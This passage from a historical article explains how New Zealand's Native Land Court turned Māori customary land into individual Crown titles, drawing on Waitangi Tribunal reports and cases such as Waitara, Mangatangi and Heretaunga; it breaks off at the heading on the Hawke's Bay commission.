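# New Zealand's Native Land Court and the conversion of Māori customary land into saleable title

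## Māori customary tenure and Crown land buying before 1862

From 1865, New Zealand's Native Land Court converted land which Māori communities held by custom into titles in the names of individuals. Māori are the Polynesian people who had lived in New Zealand for centuries before Britain annexed the country in 1840. The new owners could sell their titles, borrow against them and leave them to their children in ever smaller shares. Most Māori land passed to settlers or the government within a few decades, and historians still disagree about whether Parliament designed the titles to bring that about. The Court still sits as the Māori Land Court.

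Before the Native Land Court was established, Māori held land under customary title, meaning rights based on their own law rather than on documents. For most of the period from 1840 to 1862, the Crown (the British monarch's government in the colony) was the only lawful buyer of this land, so settlers could not lawfully buy it directly from Māori.

Much of the evidence on customary tenure and early Crown land buying comes from the Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission of inquiry that Parliament created in 1975. It hears Māori claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, the agreement Britain made with Māori leaders in 1840, and since 1985 it has been able to consider breaches going back to the signing. It hears from claimants, Crown lawyers and historians, then publishes findings and recommendations. The recommendations feed into the settlements that governments negotiate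 with iwi (tribes), but with narrow exceptions they do not bind the government (Te Ao Māori News 2025, *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Māori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti*). The findings are considered judgments on whether the Crown kept its promises, and historians are free to dispute them. Some Tribunal publications have been tested less thoroughly. *He Kura Whenua Ka Rokohanga* (Waitangi Tribunal 2016), a report on land law reform, notes that nobody had argued the historical background before the Tribunal in any detail. *National Overview* (Ward 1997), a survey that the historian Alan Ward wrote for the Tribunal, gives his own views, not the Tribunal's.

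### How hapū held land

The hapū was the kin group, smaller than an iwi, that usually held and managed land. Several hapū, or parts of them, often lived together under one prominent leader. Ward, following the historian Angela Ballara, puts the size of these communities at 200 to 1,000 people.

A person claimed the use of land through descent from an ancestor who had held it, and kept the claim alive by living there. Individuals and families held many of the rights within the hapū. Families cleared and planted their own gardens, and whoever discovered a fishing spot or a tree where birds gathered had rights in it, which some families kept secret. Relatives could rearrange these rights among themselves without involving the senior leaders. But use was "conditional upon contribution to the hapū", in the Waitangi Tribunal's words, and the rights lasted only while the holder did a share of the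 group's work, which included big fishing expeditions, building and stocking food stores, feeding guests and fighting. For the same reason, nobody could give an outsider more than temporary use unless the hapū took part through its leaders. An outsider who wanted lasting rights had to join the group and probably marry into it.

Rights were strongest around the villages and gardens. In the hunting and gathering country further out, they weakened and overlapped with the neighbours' rights, so one group could have the leading interest in a place while others took food from it. Ballara records the case of a man killed by attackers who thought he had been stealing kūmara (sweet potato) from a garden. They were dismayed to find that his basket held only fern-root, which several groups were free to dig in the same vicinity. Neighbours might agree on a rock or a stream as a marker to end a quarrel,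 but a continuous line around a group's whole territory was virtually unknown. After a conquest, the victors commonly left some of the earlier people in place and married among them, and the children of these marriages could claim both by conquest and through the older ancestors. People who had moved away kept a claim, but it faded, and after two generations without a resident relative they would have had trouble pressing it.

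English writers called Māori customary tenure "communal ownership", which is partly right, because the hapū controlled who came onto the land. Ward nonetheless finds the term somewhat misleading, because members competed with one another and had far from equal interests. When a group sold land, its members expected to receive their own payments. Lyndsay Head, who studied the letters Māori wrote to Donald McLean, the Crown's chief land buyer, found that individuals seeking payment for land made up the largest category. James Busby, the British government's representative before annexation, described the tenure quite accurately in 1835, when he wrote that every individual in a tribe had "a distinct interest in the property", though not always a separately defined one. "Individual ownership" is also misleading, because each person's interest was real but nobody could separate it from the group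 and sell it. The anthropologist Ron Crocombe, writing of the Cook Islands, preferred to speak of "owning rights in land", which is probably the closest English phrase.

Rangatira, the leaders of hapū, did not own the land. They held mana, an authority that came partly from ancestry and partly from conduct in peace and war. They decided whether outsiders could come in, settled competing claims, gave land to people of rank from elsewhere and spoke for the group, but they could not reallocate other families' gardens at will. It is less clear how far a strong rangatira could go. Te Rangikaheke, of the Te Arawa people, told a government inquiry in 1856 that he could once have sold land even against his people's wishes, as long as he had talked to them first and divided the proceeds. Otherwise, he said, they would have seized it back from the buyer. Ward concludes that even high-handed chiefs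 ultimately relied on their community's open or silent approval.

Any general account of Māori custom leaves out local differences. McLean said in 1860 that Māori had "no fixed rule" and that custom varied by district. *The Land Court In Matakaoa*, a study of one district, quotes him in criticising histories that treat all Māori as one case. His belief was convenient for a land buyer, because custom without rules would not limit purchases. Ward thinks Māori widely shared the principles of custom and applied them flexibly but not capriciously. He adds that the Court's later decisions entrenched a simplified version of custom, which is a reason to be careful with any tidy list of its rules.

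### The Treaty and the single buyer

On 6 February 1840 Captain William Hobson, acting for Queen Victoria, and a first group of rangatira signed the Treaty at Waitangi in the north. Its English and Māori texts, both reproduced in the Waitangi Tribunal's *English text*, differ in meaning. In the second article of the English version, the Queen guarantees chiefs, tribes, families and individuals the "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wish to keep them. In the Māori version she promises *te tino rangatiratanga* over lands, villages and treasured things, which the Māori scholar Hugh Kawharu translated as "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship". Waikato Regional Council's *Meaning of the Treaty* explains that the English wording stresses property, while the Māori wording stresses authority. A government could respect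 every individual's property in the English sense and still take away the hapū's authority over the land.

Article 2 of the Treaty of Waitangi also created Crown pre-emption, the rule that only the Crown could buy land from Māori. The Māori text gives the Queen the *hokonga* of land, a word for buying and selling. According to Ward, some Māori understood this to mean that land had to be offered to her first, and others that only she could buy it. He considers it unthinkable that they believed they had also given up the right to lease land or sell timber to whomever they liked. Within weeks Hobson was considering how to extend the rule to leases, and an ordinance of 1841 did so.

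Under pre-emption, a Crown agent agreed a price with Māori sellers and took a deed, which extinguished customary title and transferred the land to the Crown. The Crown then resold the land to settlers for much more and used the difference to run the colony and buy more land. Lord Normanby, the British minister responsible, had set out this policy in his instructions to Hobson in August 1839. He expected the price paid to Māori to bear "an exceedingly small proportion" to the resale price. He saw no injustice in this, reasoning that the land had hardly any exchange value until settlers and capital arrived, and that Māori would share in the rise in value through the land they kept. He also forbade Hobson to buy land that Māori needed for their comfort, safety or subsistence.

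Ward disputes the premise because harbour and coastal land already had a high value by 1840, and speculators were trading in it. A secure British title raised its value further, even before anyone built a road, and the Crown's monopoly kept that gain from the sellers. Some evidence comes from the short period when the monopoly lapsed. In March 1844 Governor Robert FitzRoy began to let settlers buy directly if they paid the government ten shillings an acre, and in October he cut the fee to a penny. In the 32 purchases under the first scheme for which both price and area survive, Māori received an average of 16 shillings an acre. Under the second they received about two shillings an acre, or one shilling and threepence by another count, on some 99,500 acres. Most of this land lay near Auckland, then the capital, so the figures don't show what remote land would have fetched. They also don't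 prove that an open market always paid well. One buyer got an island for £5 and twelve blankets and promptly resold it for £200.

FitzRoy's successor, George Grey, restored the monopoly and in 1846 banned private leases as well as purchases. The Supreme Court backed him in 1847 in *R v Symonds*, a test case between a man who had bought an island under FitzRoy's scheme and a man to whom Grey had granted it. The judges held that only the Crown could extinguish customary title and that settlers' legal titles had to come from the Crown. Justice Henry Chapman added that in peacetime the Crown could extinguish customary title only with "the free consent of the native occupiers", but he did not have to decide whose consent was required.

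### Choosing the sellers

For most of the 1840s, officials argued about whether the Crown needed consent to acquire land that Māori did not live on or cultivate. The New Zealand Company, a private colonising venture that claimed to have bought 20 million acres around Cook Strait, held that such "waste land" had no Māori owner. The Colonial Office in London had reluctantly given up that position by 1848. Riseborough and Hutton (1997), in *The Crown's Engagement with Customary Tenure in the Nineteenth Century*, argue that the government lost little by this concession, because Grey had by then worked out how to acquire the same land through pre-emption.

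Crown agents bought land by deed without anyone first investigating title. In the 1840s tribes often decided to sell at large, open meetings, but problems arose when agents bought disputed land from a tribe that claimed to have conquered it, or from a chief who had not properly consulted his own people. Riseborough and Hutton find that after Grey left the colony at the end of 1853, agents dealt more and more with compliant chiefs, often in secret. Officials had no settled view of which chiefs had the right to sell. In 1842 they paid two Waikato chiefs for an "interest" in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, because those chiefs had defeated the tribes there. Ward finds that officials kept wavering until 1860 over whether absent conquerors had a claim. In practice, the Crown could choose whom to buy from and change its criteria from one purchase to the next.

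Māori resistance to land sales grew as they lost more land. By 1860, they held only about half of Hawke's Bay and Wairarapa, according to Ward's figures. Hapū in several districts refused to sell, and many supported the Kīngitanga, or King movement, which united tribes under a Māori king. Settlers had won control of the colony's domestic government in 1856, under a franchise that excluded Māori.

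### Waitara

Crown land buying broke down in Taranaki, where the settlers of New Plymouth wanted the land at the mouth of the Waitara River. *New Zealand and the War*, by the colony's former attorney-general William Swainson (digitised by NZETC), reports that because buyers could not get the consent of everyone with an interest in Waitara, people began to think that individual members of the group might agree to sell particular portions.

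In March 1859 Governor Thomas Gore Browne, with McLean speaking for him, told a meeting in Taranaki that he would not buy land with a disputed title and would let nobody interfere in a sale unless they owned part of the land. Te Teira Mānuka, of the Te Atiawa iwi, then offered him the Pekapeka block, about 600 acres on the south bank of the Waitara River. Wiremu Kīngi Te Rangitāke, the leading rangatira of Waitara, objected at once. According to Te Atiawa's current published account, Te Teira wrote three days later that he and another owner were selling only their own undefined interests, perhaps enough ground for three or four tents.

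Letters that Te Teira and Kīngi wrote in April 1859 survive in official papers at the National Library of New Zealand. Te Teira named himself and six others as the owners and said they had inherited the land from their ancestors. Kīngi replied that Waitara was a bed that "belongs to the whole of us" and that the governor would never have it while Kīngi lived. The letters only partly contradict each other. Te Teira's family may well have had good rights to particular ground. Kīngi denied that they could sell it but, according to the government's history site NZHistory, did not challenge those rights.

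Gore Browne's test did not allow for that objection. In a despatch of January 1860 (National Library of New Zealand), he repeated that no chief could interfere without showing "some claim to the land in question". Officials began identifying each person's part of the block, but Kīngi and others refused to claim parts because doing so would have conceded the point. McLean then reported in a letter (National Library of New Zealand) that, by Kīngi's own testimony, the land belonged to the sellers and Kīngi was acting only as a member of an "anti-land-selling league". James Cowan's history of the wars (NZETC) instead says that many families owned Waitara and that Kīngi "undoubtedly exercised his right" in vetoing the sale. Cowan also thought that Te Teira offered the land in revenge after a quarrel. Cowan has the stronger case on custom, since a rangatira's say over land never depended on owning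 a plot in it.

The Crown paid Te Teira a first instalment of £100 in late 1859. On 25 January 1860 the native minister, C. W. Richmond, issued instructions, reproduced in Early New Zealand Books, for the survey to begin, at first "without any display of force". Kīngi's people, unarmed and by the iwi's account mostly women, turned the surveyors back on 20 February. The governor proclaimed martial law two days later. The Crown then signed its deed with Te Teira and some of his family, and announced that nobody disputed the title. On 17 March some 500 troops bombarded a fort that Kīngi's supporters had built on the block.

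The fighting lasted a year and ended in a truce, on the promise of an inquiry into the purchase. The inquiry was never finished. In April 1863 Grey, back as governor, decided to renounce the purchase, but his ministers did not announce this until 11 May, a week after Taranaki Māori had killed nine soldiers, and war resumed. In 1865 the Crown confiscated 1.2 million acres of Taranaki, including all of the Te Atiawa district. In the *Te Atiawa Claims Settlement Act 2016*, the Crown acknowledged that it had bought land there while aware of significant disagreement among Māori, and that the wars breached the Treaty. The Crown made this admission as part of a negotiated settlement, but against its own interest.

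The Waitara dispute was probably about more than identifying the right owners, and it is doubtful that a competent court would have prevented it. Gore Browne called the block "a comparatively valueless purchase" and said that giving way would have made Kīngi "virtual sovereign" of the district, so a ruling in Kīngi's favour would have threatened the authority the governor was fighting for. The purchase still discredited the procedure for investigating title, because McLean had assured the governor that the title was "carefully investigated" when the investigators worked for the Crown, which was the buyer.

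According to the Waitangi Tribunal, many settlers and many Māori agreed afterwards that the Crown could no longer decide who owned land and then deal with those owners. They disagreed about what should replace this system. At a conference at Kohimarama in 1860, chiefs reaffirmed the Treaty and protested strongly that the Crown had not given them a full part in making and administering the law, including land law. Settlers wanted reliable title, and many wanted to buy directly from Māori. In 1862 Parliament provided for a land court and gave up Crown pre-emption in the same Act. Parliament had no Māori members, and the government had not consulted Māori about what kind of court it should be.

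## Investigation of title: how custom became a Crown document

The new land court's main job was the investigation of title, a public hearing to decide who owned a block of land by Māori custom. A successful claim led to a document that replaced customary ownership. A court that only recognised customary rights would have enforced them as they stood. It might, for instance, have ordered a trespasser away from a family's eel weir, and the family would have gone on holding the weir by custom. Investigation also differed from registering a deed, in which an official files the record of a sale without asking whether the seller owned the land.

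Parliament ruled out simple recognition of customary rights from the start. Under section 3 of the *Native Lands Act 1862*, nothing in the Act made these rights "cognisable or determinable by any Court of Law or Equity" until the new court had defined them and issued a certificate of title naming the owners. Until then, a hapū in a dispute over its land could not rely on the Act in the ordinary courts. In 1865 Parliament let those courts hear cases about Māori land, but the *Native Rights Act 1865* required a Supreme Court judge to send any question of custom to the Native Land Court and accept its answer as conclusive.

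The preamble of the 1862 Act expressed the hope that Māori ownership would be "assimilated as nearly as possible" to ownership under British law. Parliament was more direct in 1865, when it listed among the purposes of a second Native Lands Act "to encourage the extinction of such proprietary customs" and to convert them into titles derived from the Crown. The Court had to determine what the custom was in order to convert it, and even an accurate ruling ended customary ownership of the land.

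### Who made the law

The franchise that kept Māori out of the Parliaments of 1862 and 1865 depended on individually held property, and land under customary title did not count. Parliament created the first four Māori seats in 1867, when the Court had been operating for more than a year.

In July 1862, according to Riseborough and Hutton, William Fox's government introduced a bill that would have let Māori determine their own titles and sell directly to settlers. Each settler would have been limited to one economic block, with freehold title granted only after ten years and only if he occupied the land. Fox's government resigned a few days later. Within a month its successor, under Alfred Domett, introduced a bill without those limits, which became the 1862 Act. Its sponsor, Francis Dillon Bell, told Parliament that Māori would "obtain the full benefit of their wealth". That argument had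 some force, given the Crown's profits under pre-emption. Henry Sewell, the attorney-general, voted for the bill but wrote in his journal, "I am frightened of it all". He expected it to earn Thomas Russell, one of its backers, £10,000 a year within five years.

Bell described a court made up mainly of chiefs from the district, sitting under a European magistrate. The Act applied only where the governor proclaimed it, and war kept it out of most districts. John Rogan, the government's land purchase officer at Kaipara, north of Auckland, tried the system in 1864 with leading local men as assessors, the Māori members who sat with the judge. Riseborough says they did a good job of finding the rightful owners and thinks such a court could have worked well. She may be right, but the evidence is limited because Rogan's court had an anxious buyer and willing sellers before it, the easiest kind of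 case.

Early in 1865 the government appointed Francis Dart Fenton, a former magistrate in the Waikato, as chief judge. He accepted on condition that he could found the Court on his "own principles". He replaced the local panels with a single colony-wide court of travelling judges, modelled on the Supreme Court. He also drafted the 1865 Act, according to *Native Land Court, 1865*, an entry in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. Parliament passed it within weeks and almost without debate. The Act gave the chief judge power to write the Court's rules of procedure, which had the force of law once the governor approved them.

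Māori kept a much smaller role in this system. Two assessors sat with each judge, but the governor could dismiss them at will, whereas judges held office during good behaviour. Fenton had some reason to distrust the earlier arrangement. In 1856 he had told an official inquiry that assessors chosen by the government were partial in matters concerning their own tribe. But he did not much value assessors from outside the tribe either. In July 1867 he suggested to the government that a judge might sit with one assessor instead of two, to save money.

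### From application to Crown grant

Under section 21 of *The Native Lands Act, 1865*, any Māori who claimed an interest in land could ask the Court to investigate it. The applicant did not need the agreement of others with rights there. Fenton's *Rules under "The Native Lands Act, 1865"* (1867) allowed a claim in any form that showed what the signer wanted. The chief judge registered it and called a sitting when he thought enough claims from the district were ready and their surveys were far enough along.

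The Court then had to give notice of the claim and the sitting, which it published in the *Kahiti*, the government's Māori-language gazette, and in the provincial gazette. It also sent copies to magistrates, assessors and the known parties. The Act allowed for an earlier, preliminary notice as well, but Fenton wrote in his *Report on the Working of "The Native Lands Act, 1865"* (1867), a letter to the native minister, that the Court had "long since nearly abandoned" this and other precautions. He mentioned this as a sign of how easily the Act worked. Where the Court skipped the preliminary notice, people living far from the gazette's readers had one less chance of hearing that a relative had applied.

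Section 25 required a surveyor to map the land and mark its boundaries on the ground before the Court ordered a certificate. Claimants paid for this work, often with money from a would-be buyer. Wiremu Tamihana, the Ngāti Hauā leader whom officials called William Thompson, objected that he might pay for a survey and then see the Court award the land to somebody else. Fenton thought this objection "very sensible". In some cases the Court could meet it with an interlocutory order, a provisional decision that gave the owners a fixed time to finish the survey. The Court made thirteen such orders in its first year, covering 564,000 acres by Fenton's estimate. Almost all of that area was in eight blocks belonging to Tamihana's people and a tribe Fenton called subject to them. The Court had only rough surveys of these blocks.

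Under Fenton's rules, as printed in the *New Zealand Gazette*, the burden of proof at a hearing depended on who objected. The claimant usually had first to make out a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if unanswered, and objectors could not cross-examine while he did so. An objector then took the position of a plaintiff and had to defeat the claim. If the objector was the Crown or held a Crown grant, however, the claimant counted as the plaintiff from the beginning and had to finish his whole case before the other side started. A Māori applicant thus had an advantage against other Māori that he did not have against the Crown or its grantees.

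Much else in the courtroom would have been familiar to Māori. They had always settled land disputes in public, through argument and the reciting of genealogies, and most witnesses spoke in Māori. An official inquiry in 1871 found that Māori almost universally objected to English lawyers in contested cases, because lawyers knew nothing of custom and made the sittings longer and more expensive. In the main provincial towns, however, Fenton's rules allowed only lawyers to speak for parties who did not appear in person. The judge could also punish people for contempt, and at New Plymouth the Court jailed a man for twenty-four hours for prompting a witness.

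If the claim succeeded, the Court ordered a certificate of title under section 23, generally naming no more than ten owners. It could also refuse a certificate or divide the land between several sets of owners. The certificate then went to the governor, who could issue a Crown grant, the same kind of document a settler received when buying land from the government. The grant had the same legal effect as if Māori had first ceded the land to the Crown, and it ended the rights of everyone it did not name.

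Section 75 of the 1865 Act voided any sale, promise or contract affecting the land that was made before the certificate was issued. The 1862 Act had also stopped a buyer from suing to get his money back. The more important change in 1865 was the repeal of Grey's 1846 ban on private dealing. A buyer who paid in advance could lose his money, but he no longer risked a penalty. He could also reduce his risk by backing an applicant who was likely to win. J. E. MacDonald, the next chief judge, thought the greatest evil in the system came from buyers contracting for land before the Court had decided who owned it.

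Fenton said in 1885 that he had known nothing of these deals and had been "up in a balloon all the time". Riseborough finds that unlikely, and a letter Fenton wrote to the minister in 1867 supports her. In it he said that most of the blocks certified by then had come to Court so that Māori could sell or lease them to Europeans. He also presumed that intending purchasers had advanced most of the nearly £40,000 spent on surveys.

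### The Court's rules of custom

The Native Rights Act told the Court to decide titles by "ancient custom", as far as anyone could establish it. No written code existed, and politicians did not want the Court to accept everything it heard. Bell wrote in 1862 that it might purge custom of "barbarous practices by refusing to admit these as Custom at all". After some months, Fenton told his judges to follow general principles of fairness until they had built up their own precedents. Norman Smith, a later judge of the Court, set out the results in a 1942 book. John Hutton relies on it for much of his account of the Court's doctrine in his half of the study by Riseborough and Hutton.

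A claimant needed a *take*, a ground of right. The judges accepted discovery by an ancestor, descent from an earlier owner, conquest and gift. Whatever the ground, the claimant also had to show occupation, by living on the land or by visiting regularly to fish, snare birds or grow food. Victory in battle gave title only if the victors settled on the land or otherwise took possession, and a gift needed public assent and continued use by the recipients. The judges also applied a fixed timetable to the fading of an absent family's rights. One generation's absence did little harm to the claim, two seriously weakened it and three ended it.

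These grounds came from Māori practice. Missionaries and officials described the same grounds before the Court existed, and Māori cited them in evidence at its earliest sittings, before they could have learned what the judges wanted to hear. But the judges tended to give more weight to occupation. In 1891 Chief Judge Seth-Smith held that one clear act of ownership counted for far more than "any amount of traditionary lore".

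The 1840 rule came from the courts rather than from custom. In 1866 the Compensation Court, which heard claims to land that the Crown had confiscated, held that whoever possessed land when British rule began still owned it, unless the government had agreed to a later change. Fenton applied the rule to the Ōrākei block, at Auckland, in 1869. He reasoned that if the Court accepted titles won by force after 1840, tribes that had obeyed the law would lose land to tribes that had broken it. This is a serious argument, but the choice of date made the results of the last wars before 1840 permanent. Ngāti Toa, who had conquered territory shortly before then, benefited. The people they had defeated lost any chance to regroup and return, as custom would have allowed. Judges don't seem to have applied the rule consistently at first. When Rogan heard the Tangiaro case, on the Coromandel Peninsula, in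 1867, nearly all the evidence was about events after 1840.

Rules like these could identify a group but were much worse at describing what each group held. Hutton gives the example of a large block that might contain one family's gardens, country where a whole hapū gathered food, and a stand of kauri from which members of an iwi could take timber. The Court looked for "the owners" of the block and gave everyone it named the same kind of right. It also merged the right to use land with the right to transfer it to outsiders.

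Several of the judges had lived among Māori for years, and Hutton does not think they were ignorant. He believes the Court could often find the right people for land at the heart of a hapū's territory, but that its awards on boundaries and recently contested ground were likely to be arbitrary. This seems fair, although it means the Court was weakest in the cases that most needed a judge. The judges also disagreed with one another. When Fenton sent the minister a list of the certificates the Court had issued by June 1867, he called it "remarkable how the practice seems to vary in different districts". Smith thought the rules became more or less clear only in about 1895, and by then the Court had applied them to millions of acres.

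### Mangatangi

The minute books record how this worked on particular blocks. On 19 December 1865, seven weeks after the new Act passed, the Court took up Mangatangi, in the Hauraki district south-east of Auckland. Hauai, of the Urikaraka section of the Ngāti Pāoa iwi, named the claimants. He said that his ancestor Putohi had won the land by conquest, and that he and his father had lived there and cultivated it. He said Tapiata had no claim because Tapiata's relations had stayed there only as retainers. Hatara Ngakete supported Hauai and added that Tapiata's elders had come out of the bush to work for Ngakete's father.

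Tapiata gave the opposite account, in which the conquerors lived at Mangatangi by permission of his ancestor Rangiheihei. She belonged to the earlier people of the district, whom the conquerors had nearly exterminated. She had hidden in the bush and later planted large gardens at Mangatangi. Some of the Urikaraka came across her gathering shellfish, went to see the gardens and decided to settle there, marking off a place for her. Tapiata claimed a strip along the western boundary, from the sea to the hills. He was living with his wife's people at the time, and said that if he lost this land he would have none.

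Other people then made weaker claims. Waata Hangata wanted the same strip as Tapiata, but he had never lived on the block, and the Court noted that he could not connect his ancestor with its owners. Hoterene Taipari, a leading chief of Ngāti Maru, recited his descent from Hotunui, who arrived in the *Tainui* canoe and whose descendants founded the main tribes of Hauraki. He admitted that none of his ancestors back to his great-grandfather had used Mangatangi, and nobody supported him. Hutton suggests that he may have been testing how far the Court would accept ancestry without occupation.

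When the Court sat again the next day, Tapiata announced "a friendly understanding" with Ngakete and withdrew his opposition. Hangata did the same, so the judge did not have to choose between the two histories. Ngakete handed in the names he wanted in the Crown grant, including Tapiata's and Hangata's.

The settlement may have been a good one, since it kept the peace and let Tapiata keep an interest that a judge might have denied him. But under custom the two families could have gone on gardening side by side while they disagreed about who lived there by whose permission. The Crown grant made them owners of the same block, and a list of names could not show that one man claimed a strip in the west while the others claimed the whole.

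Hutton finds many bargains between claimants in the court's early minutes, and the judges encouraged them. Some were steps towards a sale. In December 1866 Taipari and another chief, Mohi Te Hararei, were disputing the Whakanewha block on Waiheke Island, near Auckland. They left the courtroom to talk and came back agreed that the Crown grant should name them both. James Mackay, the government's commissioner in the district, was to hold the document and see that all the claimants were satisfied when the land was sold. Hutton notes that the agreement followed none of the recognised grounds of custom, but he accepts that a bargain could serve the parties better than a judge's ruling.

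When nobody objected to a claim, the Court asked for very little evidence. For the Te Ana block, on the Coromandel Peninsula, it heard two short statements, which mentioned an old conquest and said that the family had once lived and planted there. There is a reasonable defence of this apparent carelessness. The Court heard uncontested claims in between long and bitter disputes, often with the same people in the room, so somebody would probably have spoken up against a false claim, provided that the people with a reason to object were there.

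### Staying away

After 1865, someone who refused to claim part of a block, as Wiremu Kīngi had at Waitara, could lose the land. Once anyone applied, the Court decided the title on the evidence of those who attended, and a Crown grant extinguished the rights of those who did not. Those who attended and won usually had their customary rights converted into a Crown title. The land stayed under custom only if the Court refused to issue a certificate, so people who wanted no change had to go to Court and argue over ownership in its terms.

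Investors needed only one owner to apply to the Court. Sir William Martin, a former chief justice who advised the government on Māori land, wrote in 1871 that they had "no difficulty in finding the single man needed", and that the other owners were "forced to submit to the burden or risk the loss of their property". The burden was heavy because the Court listed all the claims for a sitting on its first day, so everyone had to be there at the start and then wait, often far from home, for weeks or months until their case came up.

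The Court could award title without hearing from absent people who might have objected, as it did at Torehina, another Coromandel block. In December 1865 Hera Putea told the Court that the land was hers alone. She said that two men, Te Hira and Hohipoua, had no claim and were away up the Thames with "the rebels", meaning supporters of the Māori king. The Court awarded title to her and others without hearing from Te Hira or anyone on his behalf. Her claim may have been sound, and she said that Hohipoua had already given way. But Te Hira was an important rangatira who may have been trying to prevent a sale.

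Distance, like politics, could keep Māori from taking part in hearings about their land. In 1875 Māori from the upper Whanganui River asked for a rehearing of a block in which they had interests. They lived more than 100 miles upriver and had received no *Kahiti* or other notice that the Court was sitting at Pātea, on the coast. Fenton advised against a rehearing, and five years later the petitioners learned that the government had refused it.

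Fenton took the lack of complaint as approval. In 1867 he wrote of the "entire submission of the Maoris" to the Court's decisions, and noted that Tamihana had "silently acquiesced" when it rejected his first claim. By the end of 1870 the Court had received 3,489 applications and ordered 2,619 certificates or grants, and there had been only 35 requests for a rehearing. Under the 1865 Act, however, only the governor and his ministers could order one. They had agreed to six, and the Court reversed its decision in two. People who had already struggled to pay for one hearing had little reason to ask for another. T. M. Haultain, a former minister who investigated the Acts for the government in 1871, reported that Māori were generally satisfied with the Court. He also admitted that nobody had ever circulated a translation of the Acts among the Māori of Hawke's Bay, who knew little or nothing about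 them.

The Court moved quickly, ordering title to 1,220,477 acres in the twenty months from November 1865 to June 1867, according to Fenton's return. Of these, 957,774 acres were in Auckland province. Fenton did not guarantee that the figures were exact, and he had not yet heard from some of the sittings held in June. *Return showing the Total Number of Acres* (1872), a later official table, gives the same total and shows the work spreading. In Hawke's Bay the area rose from 44,750 acres in the first twelve months to 194,624 in the next eight. These figures count all the land the Court had converted, whether or not it had been sold. Fenton complained in 1867 that an economic depression had made sales almost impossible.

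By June 1872 the total had passed five million acres. Te Ara notes that no law compelled Māori to bring their land to the Court, so in theory they could leave it under customary title. But virtually all the land they still owned in 1865 went through the Court.

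## Ten named owners: trustees by custom, absolute owners in law

The limit of ten names on a certificate of title came from a proviso to section 23 of the 1865 Act, according to an 1891 government paper in the National Library's Papers Past archive. The judges read the proviso as allowing them to name ten people or fewer if the remaining owners agreed.

People who agreed to the ten-owner limit could have quite different arrangements in mind. A rangatira who represented his hapū spoke for it only as long as it supported him. A trustee has more power because he is the legal owner, but he must manage the land for other people's benefit, and they can sue him if he does not. Trustees also normally have to act together, so one cannot sell alone. An outright owner can sell or mortgage his property without asking anyone. Many of the Māori who accepted the limit thought of the ten as representatives,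 and some judges thought the ten would have to act together like trustees, but the Crown grant made them outright owners.

The Act allowed the Court to name a tribe as the owner only on blocks of more than 5,000 acres. In evidence to a commission in 1891, digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, Fenton could recall only about two such titles. He probably did not want more, because a tribal title left the land undivided, and he said the true remedy would have been to do nothing until the owners "had marked off for each ten men their own share". He admitted that the cost of so many surveys was a real objection. Applicants who planned to sell or lease also had reason to avoid a tribal title, because a buyer needed particular people who could sign a deed.

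### Heretaunga

The Heretaunga block, on the plain of the Ngaruroro River near Napier, was large enough for a tribal title. The part the owners eventually sold covered more than 16,000 acres. The main account of the sale, available on Papers Past, is an 1873 report by C. W. Richmond, by then a Supreme Court judge, who had ordered the survey at Waitara as native minister.

Thomas Tanner, a settler, had leased the land informally since 1864. When he asked the owners about taking it through the Court, Karaitiana Takamoana, a leading rangatira, wanted the Crown grant in his name alone. He regarded the block as his to control and would accept other names only if they carried no authority over it. By Tanner's account, Karaitiana put the question to the judge, who answered that "one grantee could not sell without the consent of the remainder". Tanner remembered the judge as Munro, but Knowledge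 Bank's *Heretaunga land deal fair?* (1988) names Judge T. H. Smith. Karaitiana gave way, and about a hundred people went outside and chose ten people to be named. One was Karaitiana's half-brother, Henare Tomoana, who said they chose him to look after his hapū. Henare also wrote a list of sixteen hapū with interests in the block and gave it to the Court.

The Crown grant, dated 1 April 1867, gave the block to the ten. Local lawyers, and apparently the government's, took it to give each of them an undivided tenth, a share of the whole block rather than a particular piece. Each of the ten could sell his share, and a creditor could have the sheriff seize it for an unpaid debt. Nobody at the hearing had expected this, and even Richmond accepted the lawyers' reading with some hesitation.

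Te Waaka Kawatini, an old chief who by his own account was seldom sober, lost his share first. In late 1868 he signed over his interests in Heretaunga and several other blocks to a butcher named Parker, who had been advancing him goods and money. A lawyer named Wilson sued to undo the deed. Tanner, who didn't want a rival as part-owner of land he was leasing, then offered £1,000 for the Heretaunga share if Waaka dropped the suit and took back his other blocks. Wilson protested that Waaka's hapū and the other owners had an interest in the case, but the judge let Waaka end it, and the whole £1,000 went to Waaka's debts.

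Tareha Te Moananui sold his share in 1869 while in Wellington for Parliament. Two storekeepers he owed money to followed him there with an interpreter, and Tanner came too. The £1,500 price was all for the storekeepers, but Tanner held back nearly £1,000 until Tareha's people had signed a confirmation. Tareha called the deal a murder because the buyers had come to him on another man's land, where he had none of his people to consult. According to the report of the case on Papers Past, Richmond agreed that Tareha might have been strong enough to refuse if his advisers had been with him.

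Later that year creditors served writs on Henare, who owed more than £4,000, and on Karaitiana, who owed less. On 6 December 1869 the two men signed an agreement to sell the block for £13,500, a sum that included the shares Tanner's group had already bought. Henare's debts would have used up his share of the price, so the buyers promised him another £1,500 in yearly payments. Karaitiana threw down the pen and walked out, but returned to sign after Tanner promised him an extra £1,000. Everyone in the room understood that the other owners were not to know. Karaitiana then refused to sign the deed and went to Auckland to ask the government for a loan, which he did not get. Another owner, Manaena Tini, hid in a willow tree for perhaps two hours while Tanner looked for him. He signed when one of his creditors, acting for Tanner, offered him £50 a year for ten years.

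After the buyers served Karaitiana with a writ to enforce the agreement, six of the owners met in Napier in March 1870 to sign the final deed. They were due £7,000, of which £6,245 went to pay their debts. The buyers miscounted and paid out £2,387 in cash instead of the remaining £755. Karaitiana took the cheque, telling the others that "you have had your debts paid out of the money of Heretaunga".

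The rest of the sixteen hapū had no legal claim to the land or the money. Paora Torotoro, an owner by custom whom the grant did not name, received nothing. The sellers kept a reserve of about 1,600 acres, but the unnamed owners had no secure right even to that. Karaitiana testified (Papers Past) that the buyers first promised the reserve to him and Henare, and that it turned out to belong to all the grantees. Asked whether he had considered it his and Henare's, he replied, "Before this we thought it belonged to the whole tribe." Ngāti Hori, a group living on the Karamū block at Heretaunga, had to wait until 1889 for Parliament to give them a reserve that nobody could sell (Act in the NZETC collection).

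### The Hawke's Bay commission

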